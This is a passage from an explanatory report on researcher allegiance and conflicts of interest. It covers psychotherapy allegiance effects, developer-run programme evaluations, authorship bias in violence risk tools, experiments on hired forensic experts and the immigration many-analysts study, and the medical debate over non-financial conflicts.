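| Symptoms at the end of treatment | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Symptoms at follow-up | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Problems in relationships | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.002 |

Allegiance made no significant difference to the primary outcome (symptoms at the end of treatment), general functioning or quality of life. The team concluded that there was no clear evidence of an effect. But the estimated effect on the primary outcome was almost as large as the significant one at follow-up. Its confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 0.43 in humanistic therapy's disadvantage to an increase of 0.06, so the data are compatible with a substantial allegiance effect. The two significant results are not strong evidence, because the team tested about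 twenty possible influences on most outcomes and the result for relationships rests on only nine studies.

#### What meta-analysts believe

Meta-analysts decide which trials to include and how to code allegiance, so their own preferences can affect the answer. Munder and colleagues' 2013 review found that the size of the correlation depended on whether the meta-analysts already believed that allegiance biases results. According to the blog post *allegiance effects* (2016), those who believed this were more likely to find evidence of this bias.

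This could mean that believers exaggerate the effect, that sceptics overlook it, or that some researchers became believers because of what they had found. The 0.262 average combines both camps, so either could argue that it is wrong. Dragioti and colleagues also judged that 56 of the 146 meta-analyses had authors with an allegiance to a particular therapy, and 50 of these included an allegiant trial that at least one of the same authors had co-written.

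### Trials run by both camps

Leichsenring and colleagues recommend that academic rivals plan trials together, which is called adversarial collaboration. Each side's experts train and supervise the therapists who deliver that side's treatment. Falkenström and colleagues similarly propose "amicably competitive" teams of therapists, matched for experience and competence. The investigators still have preferences, but opposing ones, and each side can object to an unfair protocol before the trial begins. A psychodynamic expert with a say in the adolescent trial could have refused the rule against discussing the trauma.

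Matching therapists' preferences does not make a comparison fair if one of the treatments is incomplete. The only trial in Falkenström's review to measure its therapists' preferences compared behavioural with insight-oriented marital therapy, and the coders found no sign that its investigators favoured either. The therapies were equally effective at the end of treatment, but four years later fewer couples in the insight-oriented group had divorced. Leichsenring and colleagues recount that a critic then pointed out that the insight-oriented manual included general supportive techniques that the behavioural manual left out.

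Falkenström and colleagues could not test whether controlling for therapists' preferences reduces the effect of the researchers' own preferences. Six trials had tried to control for therapists' preferences, but the researchers' relative allegiance was zero in all of them. It averaged 2.1 out of 3 in the trials that had not tried.

Maddox and Berle describe a more direct test, a trial by Wilson and colleagues (2011) at two sites whose investigators declared different allegiances. If preference had affected the results, each site should have got better results with its own favoured therapy, but outcomes did not differ between the sites. This is evidence against a large effect in that trial but much weaker evidence against a small one, because detecting a small difference between the sites in how the two therapies compare takes a very large sample. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference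 of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial would need about 780 patients on each therapy at each site, or more than 3,000 in all. The sites' shared procedures may also have prevented bias that separate trials would have allowed.

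## Developers who evaluate their own programmes: bias or skill?

The developers of programmes to prevent crime or improve schooling often run the first studies themselves, and outsiders later test the programmes elsewhere. The later results tend to be weaker, and researchers disagree about why.

In a 2005 study of crime programmes, Petrosino and Soydan found that 12 of 50 earlier meta-analyses had checked whether results depended on the evaluator's influence over the treatment. Eleven of the 12 reported larger effects where evaluators had more influence. Petrosino and Soydan then pooled 300 randomised trials of programmes for individual offenders. Developers who tested their own programmes reported large reductions in reoffending, while independent evaluators found no effect. The trials covered many programmes, so differences between programmes could explain part of this gap.

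In 2009 the criminologist Manuel Eisner considered two explanations for gaps between developers' results and independent ones. The "cynical view" is that developers' financial or ideological interest in success biases their results, and the "high-fidelity view" is that developers deliver the programmes better. Eisner gave four examples of programmes that had succeeded in their developers' studies but not in independent trials, and argued that the evidence could not rule out the cynical view. As Sherman and Strang note, he also acknowledged that many programmes have succeeded in independent trials.

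### What each view predicts

| Evidence | If developers bias the result | If developers deliver the programme better |
|---|---|---|
| Measured delivery quality | The gap remains when delivery is equally good | The gap disappears when delivery is equally good |
| Sample size | The gap is largest in small studies, because developers can more easily leave a small failure unpublished | The gap is largest in small studies, because developers can supervise all the staff |
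| Choice of outcome | The gap is largest on measures that the developer chose or wrote | The gap also appears on outside measures, such as police records |
| Results at scale | The effect shrinks, and better training does not restore it | The effect shrinks, but better training restores it |

Sample size does not show whether bias or skill explains developers' results, because both would produce the same pattern. A weaker result at scale does not show this either, unless researchers also vary the training.

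### The same school programme under different evaluators

Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) used the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of education research, to compare studies that developers had conducted or commissioned with independent ones. An earlier draft covered more than 150 studies, according to Kappan, an education magazine. Effects were 1.7 times as large in developers' studies as in independent studies of the same programme, after adjusting for other features of the studies and programmes that might have affected the results, according to a one-page summary from the Society for Research on Educational Effectiveness (SREE (2020)).

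A gap of this size can change which programme a school buys. Suppose programme A has an effect size of 0.10 in independent studies and about 0.17 in its developer's studies. If independent studies of programme B found 0.13, a school that compares that figure with the developer's figure for A will choose A, the weaker programme. Schools in the United States have a reason to make such comparisons, because federal law requires low-achieving schools with disadvantaged pupils to choose programmes with positive results from rigorous tests if they want school improvement funds (*The dark side of education research*, The Hechinger Report, 2019).

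Wolf and her team also found that the programmes that developers evaluated were not simply more effective than the others, which counts against the selection explanation. But comparing studies of the same programme does not ensure that it was delivered equally well in each, because a developer that commissions a study may send its best trainers to the schools taking part.

Wolf told The Hechinger Report that there was probably some fraud but that it did not explain the whole pattern. She thought developers believed in their products and wanted studies that showed the products at their best. Developers might leave poor results unpublished, exclude pupils unlikely to benefit, or write their own tests.

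Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) found larger effects on outcome measures written by people with a possible stake in the programme than on other measures. Differences in delivery, study quality, programmes or pupils did not seem to explain the gap. The two kinds of measure overlapped only slightly in what they captured.

For example, the developer of a vocabulary programme that teaches 40 science words might write a test of those words. Pupils in the programme will do much better on it than pupils who never studied the words, but a general reading test may contain only one or two of them. Both scores can be accurate, but a school that wants better readers needs the general reading score. Developers' use of such tests fits the cynical view's prediction about outcomes, although a developer may write one to find out whether pupils learned what the programme taught.

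*Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization*, a meta-analysis, also found larger reductions in both bullying and victimisation when the developer took part in the evaluation. The reviewers could not tell whether this came from bias or from better delivery. The evidence is weaker for parenting programmes. *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program* reports that Eisner and Humphreys found larger effects where evaluators probably had a conflict of interest, but that the difference was not significant.

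### Whether better delivery explains the gap

Durlak and DuPre reviewed more than 500 studies of prevention programmes in 2008 and concluded that well-delivered programmes had effects two to three times as large as poorly delivered ones. A difference in delivery could therefore produce a gap as large as the one in education. It is harder to establish whether delivery did cause that gap, and two of Eisner's four examples support opposite answers.

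Project ALERT teaches schoolchildren to resist drugs. In the original trials, teachers delivered the lessons, and fewer pupils started using cigarettes or marijuana. In an independent trial, adults from outside the school delivered the lessons, some with teenage assistants, and the programme had no overall effect. A later analysis of the same trial found benefits in groups whose adult leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident. This supports the high-fidelity view, that developers get better results because they make sure their programmes are delivered well. However, the leaders' traits were not randomly assigned, and the analysis was done after the trial had found no overall effect.

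The Reconnecting Youth programme brings together teenagers at high risk of drug use. Independent evaluators found that it increased harmful behaviour, and that the harm grew as delivery improved, which suggests that poor delivery did not cause the failure. The developers' original study was not randomised, and more young people had refused to join the programme group than the comparison group, so the groups may have differed from the start.

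*School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion*, another meta-analysis, also found smaller effects in independent evaluations. Unmonitored programmes had larger effects than monitored ones, the opposite of what the high-fidelity view suggests. The reviewers describe this as consistent with earlier research, but the research they cite found smaller effects without monitoring, so the monitoring result needs confirmation before it can be treated as strong evidence.

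Evaluators who work closely with the police do not seem to get better results. Across 42 evaluations of strategies such as extra patrols at crime "hot spots", effects were no larger when evaluators helped to design the strategy or oversee its delivery. This is evidence against widespread bias, but it does not support the high-fidelity view either, under which expert help should improve results.

#### Functional Family Therapy

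Functional Family Therapy, a short treatment for teenagers with behaviour problems and their families, shows how hard it is to separate skill from bias. Littell, Pigott and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Family Therapy for families of youth (age 11–18) with behaviour problems*, describe an early trial by James Alexander, one of its developers. The therapists were psychology students who received about six hours of training and supervision a week. It is unclear from the reports whether anyone supervised the therapists in one of the rival treatments.

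The same trial was also open to bias. Assignment was not fully random, because one comparison group took only Mormon families. Follow-up records were available for 86 of the 99 families, and the reports included data on arrests for criminal offences for the therapy group but not for the comparison groups. Any advantage for the therapy could have come from the supervision, the assignment of families or the reporting.

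Washington State later offered the therapy through its juvenile courts, and an evaluation followed 700 young offenders. Overall, reoffending did not differ significantly between those who received the therapy and those who received the usual probation services. The evaluators then divided the therapists into "competent" and "not competent", and suggested that the therapy's effectiveness depended on competence. But these ratings were subjective, and court staff may have sent higher-risk teenagers to the better therapists. Littell and colleagues doubt that the available measures of competence are valid, and they cite another study in which how closely therapists followed the therapy's model was not related to outcomes.

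The president of Functional Family Therapy Associates was an author of a later report on an expanded version of the Washington sample. The report described the study as a randomised experiment, but according to the earlier reports, only some courts had assigned teenagers at random. Others had used a first-come, first-served rule or their own discretion.

Across 15 studies with usable data, Littell and colleagues estimated an average benefit of 0.19 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. They expect the true effect in a future evaluation to fall between −0.37 and 0.75. The evidence therefore gives a buyer little idea of what to expect, though it doesn't show that the therapy is useless.

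### When the comparison group changes too

Developers and outsiders often work in different countries, where the programme is compared with different services. In the Campbell Collaboration review *Multisystemic Therapy® for social, emotional, and behavioural problems in youth*, Littell, Pigott and colleagues (2021) examined 23 trials of an intensive home-based treatment. Its developers ran 13 of the trials, all in the United States, and independent teams ran the other ten, only three of them in the United States. Most trials compared the treatment with usual services, which in the United States involve relatively little contact, according to the review.

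Suppose 40 per cent of teenagers reoffend after the therapy, whoever delivers it. If 60 per cent reoffend under minimal American services and 45 per cent under more intensive services elsewhere, the therapy cuts reoffending by 20 percentage points in the developers' trials and by 5 points abroad. The gap would then come from the difference in services, not from bias or skill. Comparing developers with independent teams within the United States would avoid this problem, but three independent trials are too few for a precise answer.

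Sherman and Strang report a case in which independent evaluations were more favourable than the developers' own. They worked on 12 randomised trials of restorative justice conferences, in which offenders typically meet their victims to discuss the crime. The average effect on reconvictions was zero in the four Canberra trials they analysed themselves, whereas the conferences reduced reconvictions by 0.19 standard deviations (interval 0.09 to 0.29) in eight trials that others analysed.

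Seven of those eight trials were in Britain, where Sherman and Strang ran the programme and Joanna Shapland's team evaluated it. Sherman had helped arrange the eighth, in Indianapolis, but took no part in completing it. The Indianapolis effect was 0.20 and the British average about 0.18, so the conferences did about as well without the developers as with them. Changes in police leadership had hampered the Canberra trials, and Aboriginal offenders there had reacted badly to the conferences. These problems could explain the worse results in Canberra without any bias.

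The evaluators in this case are also hard to classify. In Canberra, Sherman and Strang called themselves independent, yet they trained the police and pressed them to keep referring cases. In Britain, Shapland's draft report measured how many offenders were reconvicted. Sherman suggested also counting the number of reconvictions, and this analysis found a significant 27 per cent reduction in reconvictions across the seven trials. The analysis may have been sensible, but an independent report included it at a developer's suggestion.

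### Tools that predict violence

Courts and psychiatric hospitals use risk-assessment tools to judge whether someone is likely to reoffend. A tool lists factors such as age and past convictions, and either gives rules for combining them or guides a clinician's judgement. A tool's designers may earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony, so they have a stake in its accuracy.

Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, compared studies of nine widely used tools by the tools' designers with independent studies. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends by the odds that it flags someone who does not. A ratio of 1 means the tool does no better than chance. The ratio was 6.22 (interval 4.68 to 8.26) in the designers' studies and 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88) in the independent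 ones.

Suppose a tool flags 70 of every 100 people who go on to offend. At a ratio of 3.08, it also wrongly flags about 43 of every 100 who do not, compared with about 27 at a ratio of 6.22. This difference could decide whether a prisoner is released.

Designers might get better results because they train the raters more carefully. Singh and colleagues found no sign that training or agreement between raters explained the gap, but the reports mentioned training for only 37 of 104 samples. They acknowledge that they lacked the details to test properly how well raters used the tools. Small samples do not seem to explain the gap either, since designers' samples averaged 449 people and independent ones 356.

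Designers may also use their tools on the people and crimes they designed them for. Nine of the 12 designer samples covered only violent offending, compared with 39 of the 92 independent samples. When Singh and colleagues adjusted for offence type and the sample's age and ethnicity, the designers' estimated advantage did not shrink but became less certain (p = 0.08).

Designers' results also varied no more than would be expected by chance, while independent results varied widely. Consistent use of the tool could produce this pattern, but so could designers' reluctance to publish poor results.

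The main finding rests on only ten designer studies. It also depends on Singh and colleagues' choice to group people whom the tools rated as moderate risk with the high-risk people. When they grouped the moderate-risk people with the low-risk people instead, the gap was smaller and no longer significant.

Earlier reviews had also disagreed. One found that studies of three tools reported better results when the tools' designers ran them. Three researchers who had co-written two of those tools then reanalysed the evidence on those two, including unpublished studies, and found similar accuracy whoever ran the study. Their stake in the answer is a reason to check the analysis, but adding unpublished studies was reasonable.

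None of the 25 studies by designers or translators of a tool disclosed that role as a conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked authors to disclose conflicts.

### What a buyer can expect

If a developer's results come from skill, the people in the study really do benefit. But a school or court that buys the programme may not get that benefit, because a developer might visit ten schools every week but cannot visit a thousand.

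Suppose a reading programme has an effect size of 0.30 when its developer delivers and evaluates it. Outsiders then evaluate it twice in similar schools, using the same test, and find 0.22 when the developer trains and supervises the teachers and 0.10 when the teachers have only the manual. The first drop came from changing the evaluator, which suggests bias or chance, and the second came from removing the developer's support. A school that can afford only the manual should expect 0.10, whatever caused the first drop. If it can also buy the support, it should expect 0.22 and can ask whether the extra 0.12 is worth the price.

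Some developers sell their support. Functional Family Therapy requires certified therapists and weekly meetings with a supervisor, and a new site takes about a year to establish. One analysis estimated that the therapy saved Washington State more than $14,000 per young person, but Littell and colleagues warn that the analysis relied on published results, which may exaggerate the benefit.

A trial can measure the results an ordinary buyer of a programme would get. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* recommends that the people who will later deliver the programme, such as teachers in schools, also deliver it in such a trial, and that researchers compare the quality of delivery with that in the early trials. Without this comparison, a failed independent trial is hard to interpret. *Ethical Challenges in Promoting the Implementation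 of Preventive Interventions*, a task-force report, warns that inadequate training or poor delivery can make a replication misleading and delay the spread of a useful programme.

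## Experiments on hired experts and committed analysts

In most of the studies described so far, researchers chose their own side or a sponsor chose them, so it is hard to tell whether their preference affected the results or something else affected both.

In economics, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) compared economists' predicted political leanings with their published estimates on questions such as the effect of minimum wages. Those predicted to be liberal tended to report estimates that supported government intervention, while those predicted to be conservative tended to report estimates that supported free markets. But an economist may have moved left because of what her data showed, or may work in a field whose usual methods tend to give one kind of answer. Jelveh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every such factor.

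Researchers can test whether being on a side affects people's conclusions by assigning them to sides at random, so that the groups differ only by chance before the work begins. They cannot assign beliefs this way, but they can record them before the analysis starts. This rules out the possibility that the results produced the beliefs, although people with different beliefs may still differ in training or skill.

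### Experts assigned to a side at random

Some American states can detain sex offenders after they have served their sentences if a court considers them likely to reoffend. The prosecution and the defence often hire their own psychologists to assess the risk. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) summarises studies of real cases in which opposing experts assessed the same offenders with the same instruments. The experts tended to give scores that helped the side that hired them. However, lawyers may have picked experts who already tended to give scores that helped their side.

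Experts also choose which side they will work for. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who worked in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take death-penalty cases from the defence but not from the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those eighteen rated their support for the death penalty at an average of 2.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.3 among the 140 who would work for either side or the court.

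Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, removed both kinds of selection by deceiving the experts. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two risk-assessment instruments if they returned a few weeks later for paid work on a legal case. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states signed up, and 108 came back and earned $100 per case file.

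Each expert first spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told a randomly chosen half of them that he worked for the defence and the other half that he worked for the prosecution. As a defence lawyer, he remarked that not every sex offender was likely to reoffend. As a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were more dangerous than most. In both roles, he hinted at future work for the expert, according to the blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). The legal case was invented, and all the experts scored the same three main files. Some also scored a fourth, about an offender with few psychopathic traits. The team discarded the data from four experts who guessed the truth.

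The experts used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which has a maximum score of 40, and the Static-99R, which has a maximum of 12. The PCL-R requires judgements about personality, such as whether someone is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R relies mostly on recorded facts, such as age and past convictions.

On the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect size was 0.85. If the scores follow a bell curve, this means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the side made no difference. Experts on the same side still disagreed widely. For one offender, prosecution experts' scores ranged from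 about 12 to 35 and defence experts' from about 17 to 34.

The team also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if they were facing each other in court. In 29 per cent of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. That comparison overstates the effect of taking sides, because it relies on the instrument's standard margin of error, and scores varied more than that even among experts on the same side. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average gap of three points and the 29 per cent figure imply a standard deviation of about 3.8 points on each side. With that much variation, the prosecution expert would score more than six points higher in about 13 per cent of pairs even if the side had no effect. Taking sides therefore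 seems to have roughly doubled the number of such gaps.

### Why the more subjective scale moved more

On the Static-99R, the difference between the sides was statistically significant for only one of the four files. Two experts who read the same criminal record will usually count the same number of convictions, but they can honestly disagree about whether a man is manipulative or merely polite, and a lawyer's remarks may be enough to sway their judgment. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, since the two instruments also measure different things.

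*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes a study by McAuliff and Arter of experts in cases of suspected child sexual abuse. The experts leaned towards the side that had hired them, mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. The paper also cites a study by Chevalier and colleagues, in which the way experts reported and interpreted Static-99R scores varied with the side that usually hired them. Two experts who agree on a score can still present it to a court as more or less alarming. Chevalier's experts had not joined their usual side at random, so self-selection could explain that result.

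### What caused the gap between the sides

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the experts' earlier views, or a lawyer's choice of expert, explain the gap in Murrie's experiment, but it does not show which part of the job caused the gap. Both sides paid the same fee, so the size of the fee cannot explain it. But each expert heard a one-sided account, joined a team and had some reason to hope for more work from the same employer. An experiment that varied these features separately could show which mattered.

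The experiment also had no group working for the court. The prosecution experts may have scored the offenders too high, the defence experts may have scored them too low, or both. Without a correct score for each offender, nobody can tell which side was more accurate.

The effect could be larger in real cases. Murrie and colleagues point out that real experts may deal with a lawyer for weeks, and that opposing experts may interview the offender differently or consult different sources. But real experts also expect cross-examination, which may make them more careful.

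The team looked for traits, such as experience or attitudes to sex offenders, that made some experts more susceptible than others, and found none. When asked who was most susceptible, the experts tended to name people unlike themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners, for instance, and experienced experts suspected beginners. An expert's assurance that the fee made no difference is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

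Later experiments have given mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert describe one team that produced the effect with letters from the defence or the prosecution, and another that used the same materials but did not reproduce it. In their own experiment, 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany read about an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse. Each participant learned from a letter and the summary of a phone call that they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. They then rated the credibility of the allegation from 0 to 100.

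The average rating was about 27 among participants working for the victim's lawyer and 20 among those working for the defence, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The differences among the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.06). When choosing evidence, participants working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer did, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.047). A structured method for comparing rival explanations did not reduce this difference.

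These participants knew they were in a study and received a €5 or €7 voucher or, in some cases, course credit. Murrie's experts thought they were doing real work and earned up to $400. The weaker result in Germany could come from these differences, from the German requirement that experts rule out other explanations before calling a statement credible, or from chance.

### Analysts who stated their views before seeing the data

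The best-known study of analysts' beliefs, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), started as an experiment on a different question. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave many teams of social scientists the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and pensions. Before the analysis, they asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

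The 71 teams, with 158 researchers between them, first reproduced an earlier study that had found immigration had no effect on support for social programmes. They then extended it in whatever way they thought best, producing 1,253 statistical models. The estimated effect of a rise of one percentage point in the immigrant share of the population ranged from a drop in support of about 7 percentage points at the 10th percentile to an increase of about 5 points at the 90th.

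Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, later checked whether these estimates varied with the researchers' views. They classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members strongly favoured relaxing immigration laws. They classed each of the other 40 teams as anti-immigration if at least one member strongly favoured tougher laws, and as moderate otherwise.

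| Type of team | Number of teams | Average estimate (percentage points) | Difference from moderate teams after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −1.9 | −5.7 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.8 | |
| Pro-immigration | 31 | +1.4 | +2.7 |

Borjas and Breznau found a gap of 0.085 between pro- and anti-immigration teams, or 8.5 percentage points of public support for each extra point of immigration, after adjusting for the teams' size, statistical skill, experience and academic disciplines. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 15 points. Without adjustment, the gap was 3.3 points.

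Most of the increase came from adjusting for discipline. For example, suppose sociologists tend to get estimates 6 points lower than political scientists do, and within each discipline pro-immigration teams get estimates 6 points higher than anti-immigration teams. If nine out of ten pro-immigration teams are sociologists but only one in ten anti-immigration teams is, the two differences nearly cancel out, and the overall gap is 1.2 points. Comparing teams only within their own discipline recovers the 6-point gap. The adjustment is sensible if discipline affects estimates in this way, but it can create a gap by accident.

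The researchers had separately stated whether they expected immigration to reduce support for social programmes. *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports that this expectation was almost unrelated to the researchers' views on immigration law and had no significant effect on their estimates. If the main finding is right, researchers' results followed the policy they wanted more closely than the answer they expected. But it isn't obvious which answer a supporter of immigration would want. A reader commenting on the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* points out that some libertarians favour immigration because it might weaken support for the welfare state.

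#### Five design choices

Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to combinations of five decisions:

- whether to merge attitudes to different programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as the number arriving each year
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
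- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau calculated an expected result for each combination by averaging the estimates from all the models that used it. The expected results of the combinations chosen by pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.058, or 68 per cent of the full gap of 0.085. With another measure of the teams' views, the share was 54 per cent.

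These percentages partly restate the teams' own results. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest expected results, so those expected results are the averages of what these teams found. Another team would have to use the same design and get the same answer to show that the design itself produced a low estimate.

Different designs may also answer different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the 2022 study tested several hypotheses, because the teams could choose among several measures of immigration and six kinds of social programme. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits without affecting support for pensions, so two teams could reach opposite conclusions and both be right, as could two drug companies that each emphasise the side effect their own drug avoids. The organisers answer in *Reply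 to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023) that they were imitating a common situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

Other participants had rated the teams' designs without seeing the results. Moderate teams scored highest, at 0.35 standard deviations above average, while anti-immigration teams scored 0.03 above and pro-immigration teams 0.33 below. Committed researchers may have chosen worse methods, or, as Borjas and Breznau note, reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, which are not necessarily more accurate.

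#### Why the 2022 study found no role for researchers' views

Breznau also helped organise the 2022 study, which had concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in their results. Its main regression included both the researchers' views and their design choices. If views affect results through those choices, holding the choices fixed removes the effect the regression is supposed to detect. In the earlier example of the sleeping pill that beat half a dose of its rival, comparing only trials with the same dose would show no sponsorship effect, even though the sponsor had chosen the dose.

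Borjas and Breznau therefore left the design choices out of their main regression. This change alone does not explain the new result, because the unadjusted gap, which doesn't control for design choices either, is small. The result also depends on adjusting for discipline.

### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's figures but argue that the effect comes from three questionable modelling decisions. The first, which they call a coding error, effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected it, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

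*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that the four teams stayed in the data, but each was the only team in its category of academic discipline. If the only team in a category is pro-immigration and reports a strongly negative effect, the regression can attribute that result entirely to the team's discipline. The team then no longer counts as evidence against a link between views and results.

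The other two decisions concern how to construct the outcome and how to weight the estimates. Borjas and Breznau did both differently from the 2022 paper. When Auspurg and Brüderl used the 2022 paper's approach, the effect was again indistinguishable from zero. Only three of the 84 models they estimated showed a significant effect: Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants of it.

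Borjas and Breznau had also tested many models, and found an effect in 88 per cent of 883 at a looser significance threshold of 10 per cent. Both counts can be accurate, because each set of researchers chose which models to include. All the models use data from the same 71 teams, so the hundreds that agree are not independent confirmations.

In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error false and say that nothing in the comment warrants a correction. Their original article reported similar results with two other ways of classifying disciplines. One used only the lead researcher's discipline, but the other had 28 categories for 71 teams, which could leave even more teams alone in a category. The journal, *Science Advances*, does not appear to have issued a correction.

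A preprint of the reply, by Breznau and Borjas (2026), adds that Auspurg and Brüderl have checked more than ten studies and found all of them fragile, which might indicate a bias of their own. It might also mean that they choose to check studies that already look doubtful. Either way, their record is not enough to determine what happened to the four teams.

The finding is fragile if its significance depends on four teams, whether the coding was a mistake or a defensible choice. Borjas and Breznau describe their evidence as exploratory and note that they had only nine anti-immigration teams. Some researchers may also have hidden anti-immigration views, since they knew the organisers would see their answers. However, a non-significant result from so few teams does not show that beliefs have no effect.

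### A paid role compared with a belief

The evidence that working for one side can change an expert's judgement is stronger than the evidence that political views change an analyst's estimates. Murrie's team randomly assigned experts to sides and found a clear effect on one instrument, although later experiments have not reliably reproduced it. In the immigration study, researchers came with their own views, and the statistical link between those views and their results is disputed. Neither study compared money with belief, so the stronger evidence on hired experts does not show that money matters more.

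Some experimental evidence suggests that beliefs affect how researchers judge other people's work, which bears on the medical dispute over whether beliefs can be conflicts of interest. Because experimenters cannot randomly assign reviewers' beliefs, they can instead randomly assign the conclusion of the paper under review. Borjas and Breznau describe a 1975 experiment in which psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts that differed only in whether student activists who had occupied a campus building had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when its conclusion favoured the activists. In a later Norwegian experiment on majority–minority relations, researchers rated the same study design as better when its conclusion had left-liberal implications.

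A researcher who judges unwelcome findings more strictly in other people's papers may do the same with her own findings. She might recheck the data after a disappointing result but not after a pleasing one. The immigration study could not test this because the organisers had no record of the models that teams tried and discarded. Borjas and Breznau suggest that future experiments record every step of each analysis.

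## The dispute in medicine over beliefs as conflicts of interest

In 2005 a Scottish court heard a damages claim against Imperial Tobacco over the health of a lifelong smoker. The company paid its expert witnesses well, and the other side's experts took no fee. The judge ruled for the company and thought the company's experts less biased than the unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy (2016) recount the case in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* and argue that medicine should not treat such commitment as a conflict of interest. Other medical ethicists argue that beliefs and ambitions can distort judgement as much as money can.

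Medical journals ask authors to declare their conflicts of interest, and some guideline panels stop members with conflicts from voting. If a belief counts as a conflict, these rules also apply to people who have never taken money from a company.

### The case for a narrow definition

Bero and Grundy do not claim that researchers are neutral. They think that everyone brings training, experience and opinions to research, and that personal commitment helps to keep an idea alive long enough for others to test it. But if all of this counts as a conflict, everyone has one, and institutions may conclude that they can only list conflicts and never remove them. Bero and Grundy therefore propose three tests for telling a conflict from an ordinary interest:

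- A person can, at least in theory, get rid of a conflict. An investigator can sell her shares in a company but cannot undo her training.
- A conflict pushes judgement in a predictable direction. Company money favours the company's product, but a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a debate.
- A conflict can reach far beyond one person. A company can pay many researchers at once, and Bero and Grundy argue that Coca-Cola's sponsorship steered a whole field of obesity research towards exercise and away from diet.

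They accept that personal relationships can create conflicts of interest, although the effects rarely spread. People predictably favour their friends, and a university can arrange for someone else to supervise a researcher's spouse. Their definition therefore covers personal relationships as well as money, but not beliefs.

Bero and Grundy also worry about who would be kept off committees if beliefs counted as conflicts of interest. They cite an analysis of experts whom the FDA had excluded from advisory committees because of "intellectual conflicts of interest". Each exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had excluded nobody for supporting a drug or device. The one-sided exclusions are the more worrying finding, because a decision that favours industry may still be correct.

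They would choose panels for balance instead of excluding people for their views. On a panel that awards research grants, for example, each candidate would write a short statement about their background and how it might affect their decisions. The organisers would check which perspectives were missing and invite people who held them. The rules for financial conflicts would be stricter. The chair would have none, and fewer than half the members would have any. Members with a financial conflict would leave the room when a relevant application came up.

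The legal scholar Marc Rodwin reaches a similar position from the history of the term in a *BMJ* debate, *Should we try to manage non-financial interests?* (Wiersma, Kerridge and colleagues, 2018). Rules on conflicts of interest began in the law on fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for someone else. The law bars them from pursuing their own financial gain and also covers divided loyalties. A doctor who enrols her own patient in her trial has a conflict even if nobody pays her, because what suits the trial may not suit the patient. But society has never regulated the opinions of judges or lawyers in this way. Rodwin adds that a researcher's views are visible in her publications, where opponents can attack them, while readers often don't know who pays her.

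### The case for a broad definition

Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2017), in *The dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine*, define an interest as a value, goal or obligation that comes with a relationship or practice, and a conflict as a situation in which such interests compete. A conflict of interest under this definition need not involve money, and the Institute of Medicine's definition also covers promotion and recognition.

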